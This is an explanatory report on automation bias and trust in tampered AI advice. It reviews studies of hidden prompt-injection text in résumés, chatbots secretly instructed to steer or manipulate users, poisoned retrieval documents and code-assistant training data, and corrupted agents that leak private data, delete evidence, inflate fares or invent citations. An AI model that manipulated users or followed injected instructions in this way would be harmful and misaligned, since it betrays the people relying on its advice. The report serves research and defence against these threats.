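# Why people trust compromised automated advice: automation bias, anchoring and verification shortcuts

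## What makes automated advice compromised, and when is trust in it misplaced?

Automated advice is a recommendation, answer, alert or proposed action that a person receives from software and may accept or reject. Examples include a satnav's route, a spam warning, a suggested diagnosis and a ranked list of job applicants. People are mostly right to follow it, because the software is often better at the task than they are. But they also follow it when it is wrong, and may keep following it after someone has tampered with the software. Research on wrong advice goes back decades, to studies of pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, while research on tampering is much more recent.

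Hiring is an everyday example. A recruiter asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read the résumés of ten applicants for one post and rank them. One applicant's file contains text that the software picks up but a human cannot see. The recruiter gets back an ordinary-looking list with that applicant near the top. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) cites a World Economic Forum figure that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés.

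Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how far text inserted into a résumé can change its ranking by a language model. They wrote ten artificial résumés for an IT support job, five with ten years of experience and five with five years, and added to one of them a line that contained no new qualifications. With the more forceful of two wordings, a less experienced candidate rose by an average of 6.5 places under DeepSeek-V3.2, enough to go from eighth to first or second, and by 2.6 places under GPT-4o-mini. The milder wording had hardly any effect under GPT-4o-mini. In a pool of equally experienced applicants, the inserted line gave almost no advantage under DeepSeek-V3.2 once about 80% of them were using it. The experiment is good evidence that inserted text can corrupt a ranking. However, neither model is recent,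 years of experience stood in for quality, and no human recruiter took part, so the results don't show who would have got the job.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found hidden text of this sort in about 1% of 196,682 résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ. More than 90% of it was data, such as lists of skills or invented experience, with no command to the software. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, detects hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star. The two figures cover different applicants and probably reflect different ways of counting, and it is hard to say which is closer to the general rate. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the number of cases on hireEZ rose sevenfold between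 July 2024 and November 2025. Part of that rise comes from an increase in résumés, since Zhang and colleagues found that the share with hidden text fell slightly in the most recent year. For ethical reasons, they did not test whether the text changed anyone's chances, and humans make the platform's final screening decisions.

Automated advice is compromised when someone has deliberately altered it, directly or through something the software depends on, against the interests of the person who receives it. In the hiring case, that person is the recruiter.

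The word "deliberately" excludes a great deal of harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. Their trust was misplaced, but the cause was bad software, not an attacker. Even when someone does tamper with the advice deliberately, the person nearest to the tampering need not intend it. Kingery notes that some applicants on hireEZ may have used résumé templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. If whoever made the template put the text there to sway the software, the recruiter's ranking is still compromised.

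### Where tampering can enter

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, search or a code editor. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, says agents usually consist of at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. Some agents act without asking, but others stop and propose an action, such as a payment, a reply or a code change, and that proposal is a form of automated advice.

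An agent draws on many things along the way, and someone can interfere with any of them:

- the material the system reads for the task, such as web pages, emails or résumés
- its training data, from which the model got its habits in the first place
- its memory, meaning whatever it carries over from earlier sessions
- its tools, including components that other companies supply
- its operator's hidden instructions, the standing orders that users normally never see

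NIST uses the term agent hijacking for attacks that place malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, causing it to take harmful actions that its user did not intend. Hidden instructions from the operator are an awkward case, because the operator may be the one doing the tampering. Even without a break-in, advice is compromised by the definition above when a shop sets up its assistant to push the shop's own brand on customers who would be better off with another.

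NIST distinguishes compromise from the risk that an uncompromised model misbehaves, for instance by pursuing an objective its developers did not want. The victim may not notice the difference, but it matters a great deal when deciding how much to trust the system, as the arithmetic below shows.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Other agents accept the purchasing agent's output because they have come to rely on it. The audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity. The agencies warn that a compromised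 agent can do harm "while appearing to function normally", which removes the cue that people most often use to decide whether a machine is working.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

"She trusts the software" can mean that she believes in it or that she does what it recommends. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the advice. Trust guides reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system. A recruiter with four hundred résumés and one afternoon may follow a ranking she thinks poorly of, while another who thinks highly of the software may still read every file because she enjoys it or because her manager insists. A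 questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how anyone will behave when the advice becomes unreliable.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

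False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often come from designers who forget how rare the thing they are looking for is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of tampered files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one file in a thousand is tampered with, it will raise about ten false alarms for every true one. Staff who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to what they see, and they will ignore the true alarm as well. (The same review has a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without regard to what this does to the people left in it. It does not mean an attack.)

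Misuse and disuse are patterns across many pieces of advice. A single piece of advice has four possible outcomes, because it is either right or wrong and the person either follows or rejects it.

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the person loses the benefit |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance, if rejecting or checking would have done better | Appropriate rejection |

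Overreliance means following wrong advice when one could have done better by rejecting or checking it. Someone who follows wrong advice has not necessarily made a mistake in judgement. If they had no way to check the advice and their own guess would have been worse, following it was a reasonable decision despite the bad outcome.

Judging whether a person uses advice well requires both rows of the table. A recruiter who follows 90% of the right advice isn't telling good advice from bad if she also follows 90% of the wrong advice. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when an explanation came with them, whether or not the recommendation was correct, so the explanations did not help people pick out the bad advice.

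Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how far the system deserves it. People who trust a system too much follow wrong advice more often, and people who trust it too little reject right advice more often. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to the function and to the moment. A recruiter might reasonably trust a program to add up years of employment but not to judge who will be good with customers, and her trust should drop on the day the program changes. Such changes are hard to respond to because, as Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework*, chatbot companies update their models silently, so users respond to a different system without knowing it. They also argue that the older theory, which developed around machines with bounded tasks and measurable outputs, captures only part of how people respond to chatbots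 that remember them and adapt. The distinction between trust and reliance survives that objection well enough, but it is harder to defend the idea that a user can learn how far to trust a system by watching it for a while.

### Errors that someone has chosen

A long record of good performance is a decent guide to the next case when errors are ordinary. Such errors may cluster on hard cases, but nobody has placed them to do damage. Tampering makes the record a worse guide, because an attacker picks which cases go wrong and can leave all the others alone.

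Suppose someone faces 100 decisions. A mistake loses 1 point in 98 of them and 100 points in the other two, so getting everything wrong would lose 298 points. A person working alone errs in 20% of cases, regardless of the stakes, for an expected loss of 59.6 points. An untampered aid errs in 5%, for an expected loss of 14.9. If an attacker corrupts the aid's advice in only the two high-stakes cases, its accuracy falls from 95% to 93.1%, but the expected loss for someone who always follows it rises to 204.9 points, with 200 from those two cases and 4.9 from the rest.

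| Who or what decides | Accuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 59.6 |
| Untampered aid, always followed | 95% | 14.9 |
| Aid with slightly more errors, at random | 93.1% | 20.6 |
| Aid corrupted on the two costly cases | 93.1% | 204.9 |
| Aid corrupted on the two costly cases, perfect on the rest | 98% | 200 |

Two aids with identical accuracy differ tenfold in the damage they do. Counting mistakes will not tell them apart, because the attack adds about two errors to an expected five, and the count varies by about two between batches by chance. The bottom row shows an even worse case, in which an attacker also improves the aid everywhere else. The victim would then have a system that is more accurate than the honest one but more than thirteen times as damaging to follow.

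Following the aid can still be reasonable despite the risk of tampering. If the chance of tampering is *p*, always following the aid has an expected loss of 14.9 + 190*p*. At a 1% chance, that is 16.8, far below the 59.6 expected from working alone, and following remains better than working alone until *p* reaches about 24%. A person could instead follow the aid on the low-stakes cases and decide the two high-stakes ones alone, for an expected loss of 44.9 whether or not anyone has tampered. This beats always following the aid only when *p* is above about 16%, because when there is no tampering, it discards good advice on the cases where that advice is most valuable. An easy, reliable check on the two high-stakes cases would be better than all three strategies, and where such a check exists, following the aid without using it is overreliance.

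The example is a worst case because the attacker knows which decisions are high-stakes and the victim always follows the advice. A job applicant has much less control and corrupts only their own case. Still, the résumé experiment fits the general pattern in one respect, because inserted text helped applicants most when few of them used it, which is also when it would least affect the software's average performance.

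According to Lee and See, people base trust in a machine on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it and whether that person means the user well). Purpose includes whether a source has a motive to lie, a question they take from older research on persuasion. A track record is evidence about performance, but people also infer process and purpose from it. This inference is usually harmless if nobody has tampered with the system. A compromised system still performs well on most cases, but some of its advice now serves someone else's purpose. Trust in it is therefore misplaced even if that trust exactly matches the system's average accuracy.

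### The points at which a person can fail

A recruiter could notice the effect of hidden text in a résumé, because the ranking puts someone with five years' experience above people with ten, and the visible pages give both numbers. She can miss it through mistakes at several points between receiving the list and making her decision.

A recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants may rely on the list instead of reading the files. She then either misses what the software did not flag (an omission error) or acts on its wrong advice with contrary evidence within reach (a commission error). If she does read the files, she may start from the software's ranking and judge the top candidate too generously, moving that person down one place when five would be right. She may also give up a sound doubt. Without the software, she would have said that she could not tell these applicants apart, but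 she accepts the order on the screen. If she decides to check the ranking, she may check too little, for example by confirming that the top candidate has the right job title without comparing that candidate with the one in sixth place. She may also check less over time, reading fewer files after half a year of sensible rankings than she did in the first week. An attacker can leave intact the record that persuades her to do so.

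## How often do people follow advice that has been tampered with?

The résumé experiments measured how inserted text changes a ranking, but no recruiter acted on the result. Other researchers have secretly given people an assistant that works against them, then compared their decisions with those of people who had an honest assistant or none. In experiments where people wanted help with a particular choice, roughly 40% to 60% of decisions went the way the tampering pushed, about two to three times the rate in the comparison group. When a chatbot instead inserted its message into conversations about other things, it hardly influenced people.

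### Choosing with a manipulated chatbot

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants considered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), and the other half considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that cost more in the end. Participants rated every option out of ten, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

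The neutral chatbot had instructions to serve the user. A second had a hidden aim, set by a points system. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one specific harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the good one. A third had the same aim plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
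|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The table above uses the figures from the paper's results section and detailed tables because they agree with each other and the possible outcomes in the detailed tables add up to 100% for each chatbot. The abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim.

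Even with the neutral chatbot, people switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of purchase decisions, so the tampering accounts for only about 30 of the 60 percentage points of harmful switches. "Switched to a harmful option" also covers people who moved from one harmful option to another, which is a smaller loss than giving up the good one. Still, far fewer people moved to the good option when the chatbot had a hidden aim, and moves between harmful options don't affect that measure.

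The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose. The chatbot without the list still had the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities, and it was free to come up with its own tactics. The result shows that a capable language model doesn't need to be given tactics, but it doesn't show that manipulation adds nothing to a hidden aim.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal but was told not to invent facts or deceive. Another was told to use manipulative tactics, and a third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of chatting. On public policy, the two chatbots were about equally effective, although manipulative tactics appeared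 in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and 8.8% of the other's. On some measures in other tasks, the tactics did help. They led more people to move further towards an investment they already favoured in a finance task, and more people to change sides in a health task.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a title from a real catalogue. They believed they would receive the book they picked, whereas Sabour and colleagues' participants never bought anything. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

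| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

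Choosing at random would produce about 20%. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot therefore made little difference until the chatbot was given a hidden instruction to sell, as with the shop assistant in the previous section. That instruction worked on most customers.

The experiment is better evidence of how far a chatbot can steer people than of how much the steering harms them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and a reader who took one may have lost nothing. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people in all five groups kept the book at similar rates, between 30% and 39%. The rate fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups once the researchers revealed the promotion.

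It also suggests why the steering is hard to catch. The persuading chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Shoppers picked sponsored books more often in conversations with more of this underselling, but the models chose how to talk in each conversation, so the underselling may not have caused those picks. Even if a shopper checked the chatbot's statements about the recommended book and found them all true, the recommendation could still be biased.

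*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, describes a 2024 experiment by Benton and colleagues in which participants had 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision from 40,000 words of material. Of those whose AI assistant was instructed to sabotage them aggressively, 56% made the wrong decision, compared with 19% of those with a helpful assistant. The material contained all the evidence they needed, but it was too long to read in the time allowed.

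### Poisoned documents and poisoned code

Those experiments tampered with the chatbot's instructions, but someone can also tamper with the documents a system reads. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches documents relevant to a question and then writes an answer from them. In the workshop paper *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) corrupted such a system by both planting false sources and instructing the model to reframe whatever evidence it retrieved. They then gave people and AI agents artificial decisions with known right answers.

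The manipulation cut accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents. These are the largest falls, so typical ones were presumably smaller, and the design can't separate the effect of the false sources from that of the reframing. After seeing new evidence, agents corrected their initial decisions 93% of the time, compared with 40% for people. However, the agents were worse than people at judging whether anyone had manipulated the system, which weakens the case for handing such decisions to them.

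Attackers can also tamper with advice through a model's training data. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied coding assistants whose underlying model had learned from deliberately insecure examples, which an attacker can plant in public code. The model then suggests insecure code when a particular trigger appears but otherwise performs as well as before, much like the selective attack in the previous section.

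The researchers divided 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, into three groups. One group used a poisoned code-generation tool, which writes code from a plain-English description. Another used a poisoned completion tool, which finishes what the developer has begun to type. The third had no assistant. Every developer did three programming tasks. One was to encrypt social security numbers, for which the poisoned tools suggested a weak encryption mode and a fixed key written into the program. Depending on the task, 70% to 100% of the generation group's code was insecure, compared with 30% to 80% of the completion group's. The developers with no assistant also wrote insecure code less often than the generation group.

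The experiment by Oh and colleagues had no group with a clean assistant, which is a bigger limitation than its small size or its age. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) covers 44 professional developers who did security tasks with and without an untampered GitHub Copilot. None of them wrote a fully secure program either way. Insecure code is therefore weak evidence that a poisoning attack has worked, because developers write plenty of it unaided. Better evidence from Oh and colleagues is that the generation group accepted the poisoned code itself in 70% to 90% of cases.

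Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, and found that about half trusted completion tools often or always, while only 12% said the same of generation tools. In the experiment, however, the generation tool led to more insecure code than the completion tool. The survey and the experiment involved different people, but the pattern fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. In the survey's quiz, only 18.5% could find an encryption flaw in code they were shown. Many developers probably couldn't have caught the poisoned suggestion however carefully they looked, and if their own code would have been just as insecure, accepting the suggestion wasn't overreliance.

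### Whether people notice

Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' study found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Among those considering purchases, 87% called the chatbot with the hidden aim helpful, as did 79% for the version with manipulation tactics and 97.5% for the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were about 86%, 76% and 87%. Without being prompted, 13% of the hidden-aim group and 29% of the tactics group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the purchase tasks, compared with 8% and 10% for emotional problems. Others may have had suspicions that they didn't write down.

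When Salvi and colleagues asked participants directly about bias, only 22% of those who had used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, as did 15% of those who had used the covert one. But concealment also cut the share of sponsored choices from 61% to 41%, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have less influence.

Telling people that advice may have been tampered with helps less than one might expect. Choi and colleagues found that even after disclosure, only 60% of people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation. The false-positive rate was 30% for people and 48% for the AI agents. As with the detector of tampered files in the previous section, false alarms would far outnumber true ones. If one system in a hundred is compromised, people with these rates will be right about 2% of the time when they report tampering.

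People can also notice that advice is bad without working out why. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.5 argued for answers to science, logic and probability questions. In the first of four experiments, 123 students each discussed five questions with it and learned the right answer after every conversation. For some students, it argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. On the fourth, which they had felt sure about beforehand, it persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with. On the fifth, which they had felt unsure about, it persuaded 61%, compared with about 40% expected by chance. These students knew that the assistant was unreliable, but they rated it about as likely to have made errors (5.7 out of 7) as to have had instructions to mislead them (5.9).

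Without feedback, the students had little basis for judging the advice. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

For another group in the first experiment, the assistant was right on the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued for a false answer with 24 of these students and persuaded 96% of them. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because the group was small and the students had little confidence in their own answers to that question, but this was a direct test of a selective attack.

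### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A much larger experiment points the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a full chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the views of 1,422 participants on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them ended the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

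Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7 points). The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The gap between this result and Sabour and colleagues' could come from the topic, the stakes, or the difference between a real opinion and an imaginary purchase. People already have views about government payments, but not about an invented, unbranded fitness tracker. None of these explanations can account for the tenfold difference within Velez and colleagues' experiment, because both groups came from the same pool of voters and answered the same questions about the same policy. On a common scale, only the covert campaign's effect differs much from the earlier results. The open conversation's effect is not far from those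 of Sabour and colleagues' manipulated chatbots, which raised people's ratings of the hidden target by 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations compared with the neutral chatbot.

The gap is probably mostly due to how rarely and briefly the message came up. Basic income was mentioned in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Among people who did encounter the message, the estimated effect doubles to 0.068 standard deviations. It roughly doubles again, to 0.14, among those who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, which suggests that the effect fades. That comparison isn't a fair experiment, though, because membership in the last group depended on what people chose to talk about. The rest of the gap to 0.36 may come from length,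 since the covert mentions had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. However, more openings didn't produce more persuasion, so additional brief mentions might not have helped.

A side experiment in the same study suggests that secrecy did not make the difference. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably to half of them. Those people's views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the change remained three weeks later. Covert influence can therefore work on some subjects.

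Someone who asks which tracker to buy has already raised the subject, is paying attention and intends to act on the answer. The same is true of a recruiter who asks for a ranking or a developer who asks for code. They also tend to act straight away, so the influence has to last only until they click. A political campaign's chatbot, by contrast, has to wait for voters to bring up the subject, and its effect has to last until polling day. Velez and colleagues' result is reassuring about elections, at least for a restrained campaign of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about compromised advice that people have requested.

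Prior views do seem to matter in the other experiments. Before the conversation, Sabour and colleagues' participants rated the good purchase less than one point above the hidden target on the ten-point scale. For emotional problems, the good option led by 1.1 to 1.4 points, and fewer people switched to a harmful one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the assistant changed people's first answers less often when they were surer of them, so people who are unsure what to choose, and for whom advice is most useful, are also the easiest to mislead.

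There is less evidence on how people respond when they have something at stake. Salvi and colleagues' readers were choosing a book worth a few dollars, and most still took the chatbot's suggestion. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to give up some of their bonus to act on their decisions. In the finance task, both chatbots led more people to put money down than the information cards did. In the policy and health tasks, the chatbots changed what people believed but had no detectable effect on whether they paid. Sabour and colleagues' figure of around 60% for imaginary purchases is therefore likely to be higher than the rate for real ones. For ethical reasons, researchers can't let participants lose much, so these experiments don't show whether a person about to approve a large payment would check more carefully or rely on the assistant even more.

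## Which errors do users make when their AI agent is compromised?

The experiments in the previous section recorded what people decided after receiving tampered advice, but they provide little evidence about why people missed the tampering. To study this, researchers built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which people do realistic tasks with an AI agent whose inputs, memory or tools the researchers have corrupted. In a study published in February 2026, they sorted the ways people missed the problem into six failure modes and compared three kinds of warning.

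The study provides reasonably good evidence that an interrupting alert gets more people to notice something. The failure modes are sensible hypotheses, but they rest mostly on participants' comments. Technical specialists noticed less than other people, but that result could easily be chance.

### Nine tasks with a corrupted agent

The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. About 70% were under 35, 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, 39% worked in IT or another technical job, and half used language models every day. Each spent about 40 minutes on the study and did three of the nine tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the tampering worked 98.9% of the time in advance tests, so nearly every task produced compromised output.

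| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | An odd foreign spelling appeared in a letter |
| Pick the best job candidate | One applicant's qualifications looked better than they were |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | A patient who was not severely depressed got a dangerously high score |
| Assess a candidate's code | The assessment was flawed |
| Answer a question by web search | The agent stopped searching and made up its citations |
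| Add a software library | The agent recommended a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | The flight booking mentioned the user's heart surgery |
| Reply to emails | The agent sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence |
| Choose a ride | The agent added $10 to one company's fare |

The main question was whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, a generous standard. They were much stricter about identifying the problem, which required a correct description of how the attack worked. A participant who noticed that heart surgery had no place in a flight booking but blamed a bug would presumably not have counted as identifying the problem, despite noticing the error that mattered.

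Neither measure shows whether people relied on the advice, and people can notice something wrong and still rely on it. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes 21 people who wrote code with a manipulated assistant. One remarked that the chatbot's website lacked a secure connection but submitted the vulnerable code anyway. Another submitted clean code and attributed the anomaly to something left on the clipboard. HAT-Lab's main measure would count both as having noticed something, although only the second avoided the harm.

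### What the warnings changed

Each HAT-Lab participant saw one of three warnings. The first was a disclaimer at the start of the experiment. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every reply from the agent. The third was an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious and stayed until the participant acknowledged it. The rate of noticing was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. People correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. (One passage calls these last two figures rates of noticing, but the paper's conclusion treats the 2.7% as correct identification, which fits the other numbers.)

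The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is almost certainly a share of tasks. The disclaimer group had 183 people, and 8.6% of 183 is 15.7, which is not a whole number of people. If each person did three tasks, 47 of 549 tasks gives the right percentage, and the rates for the other two groups also work out to whole numbers of tasks. The paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so more than a quarter seem to have noticed something at least once, which is more encouraging than the 8.6%.

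The paper also reports its group sizes inconsistently. According to the text, random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60. Only the sizes in the tables reproduce the reported overall rate of 14.1%. If the tables are right, three times as many people saw the disclaimer as saw the alert, and the paper doesn't explain why. The gap between 8.6% and 25.0% is too large to be due to chance in small groups, but it would be less convincing if the researchers had recruited the groups at different times.

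The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Share who noticed something | Disclaimer | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Emails | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the time, effort and skill needed to find out whether advice is right. A person who stops to look can see a strange spelling in a cover letter, and can quickly find out that a cited article doesn't exist. But to discover that the agent has inflated one fare, they have to get the real price from somewhere else. An alert can prompt people to check, but it can't help them much if they have no practical way to do it.

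This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the 50% is ten people and the 15% is three. With so few people, the difference between the gain in web search and the gain in travel could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't measure how hard each check was, and they seem to have judged it after seeing which tasks improved.

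A more serious gap is that no participant worked with an untampered agent, so nobody can tell how often people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test that counts only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion", and recommends scoring false alarms as well.

Signal detection theory, the standard tool for such tests, separates the ability to tell bad output from good from a general readiness to object. It measures the ability with the formula

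*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that people flag, the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs they flag, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose people would have flagged 1% of good outputs with only the disclaimer and 5% with the alert. *d′* would then be 0.96 with the disclaimer and 0.97 with the alert, so the alert would have made people more willing to flag outputs but no better at telling good from bad. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1% with the alert, *d′* would have risen to 1.65, a large improvement. HAT-Lab's results are consistent with both cases.

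Other researchers have avoided this problem. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* uses a test of 40 emails, some safe and some phishing, and scores people on how well they tell the two apart. In the *RogueAI* (2026) game, players questioned AI agents and correctly picked the deceptive one in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

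The rise in correct identification from 2.7% to 17.2% is the best evidence that HAT-Lab's alert did more than make people suspicious, since vague unease doesn't enable anyone to describe an attack. But the test was easier than real use, because the alert appeared when something really was wrong, whereas a real detector would also raise false alarms. People still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks with the alert.

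### Six explanations for a missed attack

The six failure modes come from what participants wrote about their experience. The modes describe what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers don't report how many people showed each one. The researchers also don't report whether a second person would have sorted the comments the same way.

The researchers consider task-focused tunnelling the most basic error and think it affects everyone. People become so absorbed in finishing the task that they have no attention left for signs of danger. One IT professional said they missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems", and only 24% of people noticed the opening disclaimer, though people routinely skip disclaimers even when they have nothing else to do. The tutorial before the experiment encouraged a natural, task-oriented frame of mind, so it may have caused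 some of the tunnelling. People who reported more stress noticed about as often as the others (8.2% and 8.4%), whereas one would expect them to notice less if the cause were an overloaded mind.

Partial verification means checking the first few things an agent does and trusting the rest if those look right. One student described doing this, and another participant trusted the agent's logic and checked only for "simple syntax errors". Before the experiment, 76% of participants claimed to check AI output often, so many of them may have been checking in the wrong place.

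Better evidence for this mode comes from outside HAT-Lab. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had planted these faults, so the experiment studied wrong advice rather than an attack. In 65 of 71 such tasks, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory test, but they fixed the fault in only 28. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, people produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't realise what it meant.

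Utility override means ignoring a risk because the agent is so useful. The evidence is a comment from an IT professional who had "security concerns" but was impressed by how much manual work agents could save. This person may not have made an error, since following a good aid can be the better choice despite some risk of tampering. Calling it an override would require showing that the person saw a particular danger and could have avoided it without too much extra work.

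People show algorithmic adherence when they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe, and let it make judgements for them. In Lee and See's terms, they treat evidence about performance as if it were evidence about purpose. One participant was happy to supply the information and leave "the rest" to the AI. The researchers believe technical staff are especially prone to this error because they are good at judging performance and then mistake good performance for security.

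Transparency preference is the least intuitive of the six: a warning can increase trust because people take it as a sign that a careful system is looking after them. Among participants who missed an attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported a larger increase in trust than those who had seen only the disclaimer. They also rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5 with the alert, 4.12 with the disclaimer). One participant who failed to spot the problem said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

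The researchers report a difference between groups only for this mode, but the comparison is flawed. The alert helped some people notice the attack, which removed them from the group that missed it. Those who remained may already have been more trusting.

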